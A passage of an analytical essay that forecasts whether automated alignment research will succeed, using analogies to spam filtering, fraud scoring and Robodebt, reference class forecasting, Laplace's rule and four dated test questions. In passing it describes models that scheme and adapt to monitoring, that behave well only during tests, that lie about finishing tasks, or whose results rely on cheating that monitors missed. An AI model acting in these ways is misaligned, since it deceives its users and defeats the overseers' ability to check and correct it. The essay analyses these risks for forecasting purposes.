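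The rapid progress that OpenAI reports makes both outcomes more plausible. A better AI model can also be a better alignment researcher, whereas spam filters improved only when people improved them. But the next model may also arrive sooner, leaving less time to learn from the current one's failures.

Even a successful programme might never finish. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that AI safety needs continuous work, because people disagree about values and change their minds, rare failures add up when millions of people use a system, and systems that behave well individually can produce bad results together. Some of Großmann's other arguments rely on worst-case mathematical results, which don't rule out solving narrower problems. If Großmann is right about the need for continuous work, alignment, like spam, will never reach the third level of success.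 That would be tolerable only if people could recover from the remaining failures.

### Who pays for a wrong verdict

A bank tolerates more fraud when its customers bear the losses, and an AI developer may likewise tolerate more risk when others would bear most of the damage. Suppose that delaying a model for more tests costs its developer $1 billion. Releasing it could cause $10 trillion of damage, but the developer can't lose more than its own value, say $1 trillion. By the formula for a bank's threshold, the developer saves money by delaying only if the probability of disaster is above about 0.1 percent. If it had to bear all the damage, the threshold would be about 0.01 percent.

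AI developers have reasons for caution that Meta lacked with scam advertisements. Their decision-makers could be among the victims of a catastrophe, whereas Meta earned money from the harm itself. Carlsmith adds that companies need reliable ways to evaluate AI work to sell it, so they will pay to solve much of the problem anyway. This argument is most convincing for failures that customers notice, such as a coding agent that lies about finishing a task, but customers are unlikely to notice that a model would behave differently if it had more power.

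### The closest past case for each part

Training models out of known failures, such as sycophancy or obeying hidden instructions, is most like statistical spam filtering. Developers have examples and can measure the results, but will need new examples as new failures appear. Checking a model against a list of known jailbreak prompts is closer to matching known abuse images, because it works well on copies and is little help with anything new.

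Monitoring agents for cheating or scheming resembles card fraud scoring. The target is rare, so somebody has to examine many false alarms, and a scheming model would adapt to the monitoring, as criminals do. The important difference is that cardholders notice missing money and report fraud that the bank's software didn't catch, while there may be no victim who notices a subtle flaw in a piece of alignment research.

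Choosing research directions and judging whether an idea is promising are more like hate speech moderation. Experienced people disagree about the answers, so a model can match the average reviewer without anyone knowing whether the average reviewer is right.

The final safety assessment uncomfortably resembles Robodebt, which could not distinguish an honest claimant from a dishonest one with the same yearly income. Likewise, a safe model and one that behaves well only during tests could have identical test results. People exposed Robodebt's errors by producing their payslips, and reliable readings of a model's internal states might similarly expose errors in a safety assessment. Australia cancelled the debts and refunded money years later, but the harm from releasing a dangerous superintelligence may be irreversible.

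## How far should these cases move a forecast?

The promises made about spam, moderation and fraud are some guide to the promise of automated alignment research, because each part of that research resembles a different older problem. They are harder to turn into a probability, since there are only a handful and people remember some of them because they failed. If a forecaster is confident that automated alignment research will work, these cases justify lowering that forecast by between a few and a dozen or so percentage points. They justify a larger reduction to a forecast that it will solve alignment completely.

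### Forecasting from similar projects

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team that was writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had done, a member who was an expert on curriculum development recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. According to Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

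The expert's written forecast took an inside view, based on the team's own plan and progress. When he recalled the other teams, he switched to an outside view, which sets aside the details of a plan and relies on the outcomes of similar ones. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, which makes their forecasts too optimistic.

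Reference class forecasting is a procedure for taking the outside view. The forecaster finds a set of similar past projects (the reference class), works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg found that railways cost on average 44.7 percent more than planners had forecast. A planner who estimates that a railway will cost £100 million should therefore expect to spend about £145 million, unless there is good evidence that this railway is unusual.

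Flyvbjerg blames such errors on sincere optimism and on strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately understate costs to win approval. Either could distort an AI company's dates, since a bold date can help it attract investors and staff. The outside view corrects for both because it doesn't depend on what the planner believes or says.

Reference class forecasting has a fairly good record where data are plentiful. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 articles in *Reference class forecasting* and found that the method often beat conventional cost estimates, though one study found it unnecessary for Icelandic road building, where existing forecasts were already accurate. Several studies found that it works well only if the past projects are similar enough to the new one. But including only similar projects leaves fewer of them, which makes their average less reliable.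 Flyvbjerg concedes that a suitable class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the past.

### Which cases count as similar?

A forecaster can choose the reference class that gives the answer they want. A sceptic can place automated alignment research among promises that software would end a harm that software had made easy to cause, while an optimist can place it among tasks that people once thought AI could not do. Both can say they are taking the outside view. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it, and that versions of this problem affect the other main interpretations of probability as well as frequentism.

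LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* describes a dispute between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky over how to forecast the distant future. Hanson argued that forecasters should look for similar past cases, an approach called the outside view, instead of trying to picture what will happen. Yudkowsky replied that this leads to "reference class tennis", in which each side insists on its own class of past cases and neither can win. For example, one person might compare the internet to the invention of agriculture, while another compares it to television. He also pointed out that the experiments supporting the outside view compared very similar things, such as one year's Christmas shopping with the previous year's.

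In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised using more than one reference class. If the classes give similar answers, the forecast is probably about right. If they differ, as they clearly do for automated alignment research, the forecaster needs to think more.

Flyvbjerg's method works best when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. Railway projects easily meet this condition, but automated alignment research probably doesn't, since none of the older tools could help design its successor and none risked an irreversible catastrophe. Counting the older promises is therefore closer to drawing an analogy than to using Flyvbjerg's method. The count is still worth making, mainly because the arithmetic shows how weak the evidence is.

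### The promises, scored

In the table, a "yes" requires evidence that the promised tool worked or that the harm fell, whatever the cause. A dash means the promise has no known deadline.

| Promise | Deadline | Tool works | Harm falls | Problem closed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graham: filters that learn might end spam | – | Yes | Yes, with a good filter | No | Partly right |
| Gates: spam will be solved | January 2006 | No | Yes by 2008, mainly thanks to filters | No | Broken |
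| Zuckerberg: AI tools will handle nuances of hate speech | April 2028 | Open | Yes | No, and not promised | Open |
| Michigan: MiDAS can judge benefit fraud without staff | – | No | No | No | Broken |
| Australia: Robodebt will save A$4.7 billion | – | No | No | No | Broken |
| Netherlands: extra monitoring will recover €25 million a year | Every year | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown |
| Amsterdam: Smart Check will select cases fairly | – | No | No | No | Abandoned |
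| *Pessimist:* Bowers expects filters to fail | One year after wide use | Predicted failure, wrongly | Predicted worse inboxes, wrongly | Predicted failure, rightly | Mostly wrong |

Leaving out the pessimist and the cells marked open or unknown, the tool worked in one of five cases, the harm fell in three of six, and nobody closed the problem in any of the seven. The harm fell more often than the tools worked partly because something else can reduce a harm, as filters did in Gates's case. Zuckerberg's promise also counts at the second level (whether the harm fell) but remains open at the first (whether the tool worked).

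Some of these scores are debatable, and with so few cases, each scoring decision matters. Gates would do better if judged by his spokesman's milder forecast, and Amsterdam's trial ended before it could have reduced much harm.

### What seven promises can show

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, converts a short record into a probability. The question is how likely the next attempt is to succeed after r successes in m attempts. Zabell (1989) gives the derivation, which averages over every possible underlying success rate p from 0 to 1:

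∫ pʳ⁺¹(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʳ dp / ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʳ dp = (r + 1) / (m + 2)

With no successes in seven attempts, the top integral is 1/72 and the bottom one is 1/8, so the answer is 1/9. The rule never returns zero. This is sensible because seven failures don't prove that an eighth attempt must fail.

The same calculation gives a range that has a 90 percent chance of containing the underlying success rate, if the rule's assumptions hold:

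| Level of success | Record | Chance for the next promise | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool works | 1 of 5 | 2/7, or 29% | 6–58% |
| The harm falls | 3 of 6 | 4/8, or 50% | 23–77% |
| The problem is closed | 0 of 7 | 1/9, or 11% | 1–31% |

The ranges are so wide that the first two mostly overlap. A single case can also change an estimate a lot. If Graham's filter had failed too, the record would be zero out of five and the first estimate would be 1/7, or 14 percent, instead of 29 percent. If Zuckerberg's tools can handle nuance by 2028, that estimate will rise to 38 percent, and if they can't, it will fall to 25. The table excludes promises about AI research because it is meant to help forecast them, but adding Leike's missed date for an automated alignment researcher would also lower the first estimate to 25 percent.

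The same standard applies to sceptics. Bowers's one failed forecast about filters gives the next such forecast a 1 in 3 chance of being right, but it is almost no evidence about sceptics in general.

Zabell notes that the rule assumes independent attempts and treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand. The older promises don't fit either assumption well. Graham and Gates both get credit for the same cleaner inboxes, and the four benefit systems had much in common. Similar failures are weaker evidence than independent ones, so if the seven promises amount to only three separate cases (spam, moderation and benefits), the chance of closing the next problem rises from 11 to 20 percent. If they are alike enough to count as two, it rises to 25 percent.

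The other assumption sets the rule's starting estimate at 50 percent, before any cases are counted. That is generous for something as rare as solving a problem permanently. Someone who started at 10 percent, as confidently as if they had seen one success in ten attempts, would arrive at 1/17, or about 6 percent. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* warns that the rule does particularly badly when the record is short and other knowledge suggests a long wait, and it recommends including that knowledge in the starting estimate.

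Tom Davidson did this in 2021 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that his central estimates ranged from as early as the 2030s to the middle of the century, depending on what he counted as one attempt and how fast investment in AI research was growing. A choice about what to count can therefore move a date by a decade or two, even in a more careful version of the method.

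### The successes nobody remembers

Flyvbjerg had a database of hundreds of projects, whereas the promises in the table are mostly famous ones. Gates's forecast is famous largely because it failed. Few people remember who promised that chips would stop card counterfeiting, because the chips worked and customers stopped thinking about the problem.

This can distort the record badly. Suppose technologists make 100 promises and keep half, and people remember 25 of the 50 broken promises but only 5 of the 50 kept ones. Technologists will have kept only one in six of the promises people remember.

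Three tools from the older cases came without a famous promise: chips in cards, matching of known abuse images, and card fraud scoring. All three work, and the two for cards also count as successes at the second level. Adding them to the table gives four working tools out of eight, which raises Laplace's estimate from 29 to 50 percent. At the second level, the estimate rises from 50 to 60 percent. At the third, it falls from 11 to 8 percent, or rises to 17 percent if one regards counterfeiting as closed.

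Failures can also go unreported, because a company that drops a disappointing fraud detector has no reason to announce it. Smart Check might be little known if journalists had not investigated it. A fair count would start from a list drawn up before the results were known, such as every fraud detection contract a government signed in a given year. Without such a list, the true success rate for these tools could be well above or below the table's figure. The third level is less sensitive to selection, because a problem that software had permanently solved would be hard to miss in three fields as heavily studied as these.

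### Combining the record with other evidence

A forecaster can combine the inside and outside views. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a simulation study by Bordley in which a combined forecast had a smaller error than either view alone. They also describe a method by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer that gives more weight to the past cases most similar to the new one.

Suppose someone who has read about Anthropic's experiments gives automated alignment research a 60 percent chance of reaching the first level of success, and holds that view about as firmly as if they had seen 6 successes in 10 closely related cases. Adding the table's one success in five lowers the estimate to 7 out of 15, or 47 percent. If each older case gets half the weight of a closely related one, the estimate is 6.5 out of 12.5, or 52 percent. Including the three quiet successes, also at half weight, raises it to 57 percent.

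If the same person is also 60 percent confident that AI will fully solve the alignment problem, the table's seven failures reduce this to 35 percent at full weight and 44 percent at half weight. The older cases should worry someone who expects a finished solution much more than someone who expects a useful tool. In both calculations, the starting belief affects the result more than the old promises do, and better evidence about alignment research itself should soon matter more than either.

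### Forecasts that underrated AI

Giving past failures too much weight also leads to mistakes. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Reference class forecasting would have prevented some projects that lost money, but it would also have rejected others that were worth building.

Laplace's rule assumes that the chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next, but recent AI progress shows that it can rise quickly. Mazeika, Geralnik and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent in November 2026, more than sixteen times as high. Agents still failed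 on more than half of the projects, but a forecast that assumed the 2025 rate would hold would have been far too low.

Some forecasters did better. In February 2026, traders in Manifold's play-money market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* had a median forecast of about 30 percent for the best score by the end of the year, and gave a score of 40 percent or more about a one in three chance. They were somewhat too cautious, but the result was well within the range they considered possible.

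A larger test began in 2022, when 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on risks to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were "superforecasters" with a proven record of accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. Language models scored much higher than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Good forecasters often start from reference classes, which may have held their estimates down, although the result doesn't show that this was the cause.

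Older predictions about AI tended to err in the other direction. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities. The most common predictions put this 15 to 25 years away. Fifteen of the 95 had already failed, and their waiting times had much the same spread as the rest, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer forecasters were making the same mistakes.

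Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reported that experts did no better than non-experts, but that claim has not held up. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their data did not record who was an expert. They had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of an argument, so the same person could appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession. Among people working on AGI, 54 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27 percent of other AI researchers. The tendency to predict that AGI was a couple of decades away was real, but it varied a great deal between groups.

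The 15 failures also have a selection problem. In 2012, a prediction could have failed only if its date had passed without human-level AI, so every failed prediction was too optimistic. Someone who said in 1970 that AI would take two centuries could not yet have been proved wrong. Pessimistic forecasts can fail only when the technology arrives, so a tally taken before then will make pessimists look more accurate than they are.

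Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that needs only effort and money from progress that needs a new insight, whose timing is much harder to predict. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and they took its age as a hint that nobody was about to solve it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof came 14 years after their paper, so the hint was reasonable, but needing an insight is no longer a good reason to expect AI to fail at a problem. However, a computer could check that proof, and it can't check a judgement that a new AI system is safe in the same way.

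### Four questions with dates

The best response to a weak reference class is to collect better evidence. Armstrong and Sotala found that experts judge best when they can break a problem into parts and quickly learn whether they were right, which long-range AI forecasts rarely allow. Shorter-term questions about automated alignment research would give forecasters some of that feedback.

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) predicted in March that AI would almost fully automate well-specified technical work, such as running a defined experiment, within 6 to 12 months, or by March 2027 at the latest. Africa expected AI to be of only modest help in turning vague concerns into precise questions, perhaps doubling people's output, and did not expect it to "substantially" automate research judgement by September 2027. The forecast for technical work looks ambitious,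 since OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, although not all of those tasks were well specified. The forecast for judgement needs a measure, because people could disagree about what counts as "substantially" automated.

The following questions have measures. Each resolves as "no" if nobody publishes a suitable test by the deadline.

1. *Can agents win a fair contest on known failures?* By 31 December 2027, a group independent of the agents' developer publishes a contest covering at least five alignment failures. Human researchers and agents get the same budget and the same number of test runs. The agents do better on hidden benchmarks for most of the failures.
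2. *Can agents do open-ended alignment research?* By 31 March 2028, agents and human researchers write papers on at least ten alignment questions with no published answers. Expert reviewers who don't know who wrote which paper rate the agents' papers at least as highly on average.
3. *Can people catch the errors?* By 31 December 2027, researchers plant at least 50 errors in AI-written alignment papers, each serious enough to change a conclusion. Reviewers, with any AI help they like, find at least 80 percent of the errors and wrongly reject no more than 10 percent of the sound papers.
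4. *Does a product become safer?* By 31 December 2028, a developer publishes a randomised comparison among real users. A training method that agents devised reduces a named misbehaviour, such as sycophancy, by at least a quarter.

The estimates below are judgements. They separate the chance that someone publishes the test from the chance that it succeeds if published, so that an unpublished test isn't mistaken for a failed one.

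| Question | Test published | Success if published | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fair contest | 60% | 85% | 51% |
| 2. Open-ended research | 55% | 65% | 36% |
| 3. Catching errors | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 4. Safer product | 20% | 75% | 15% |

The first estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's experiments, in which agents outperformed people but had more chances to test and revise their work. It should rise if an outside group reproduces those results with the code Anthropic released. It should fall if human researchers catch up once they can see their scores, or if someone finds that the agents' best results depended on cheating that the monitors missed.

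For open-ended research, the poor papers that Kirgis and colleagues received count against the agents, but the jump in the Remote Labor Index is a reason not to assume that newer models will do as badly. Suppose Kirgis and colleagues repeat their test with newer models and get papers that the original researchers would accept. If that result is three times as likely when agents will pass the 2028 test as when they won't, the chance of success in a published test should rise from 65 to about 85 percent, and the overall estimate from 36 to 47 percent. If models keep improving on scored tasks but still drop their ambitious goals and present weak results as findings, the estimate should fall.

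The third question has the lowest estimate because the errors that matter most are the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* identifies the closest existing experiment as one by Marks and colleagues, in which several teams examined a model that had been tampered with. Even a small trial with simple errors would be informative. If reviewers missed those errors, we would have little reason to expect them to find subtle ones, and the estimate should drop to almost zero. If they caught nearly all of them, the estimate should rise only modestly, because simple errors are easier to catch.

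Developers choose which product tests to publish, and they have more reason to publish successes. The fourth question therefore combines a low chance of publication with a high chance of success. For the same reason, a test announced in advance would be much better evidence than one announced only with its result. The estimate should rise if a developer commits to such a test, or if an agent's method still works after the further training a model needs before release. It should fall if the benefit disappears during that training, however good the benchmark scores were.
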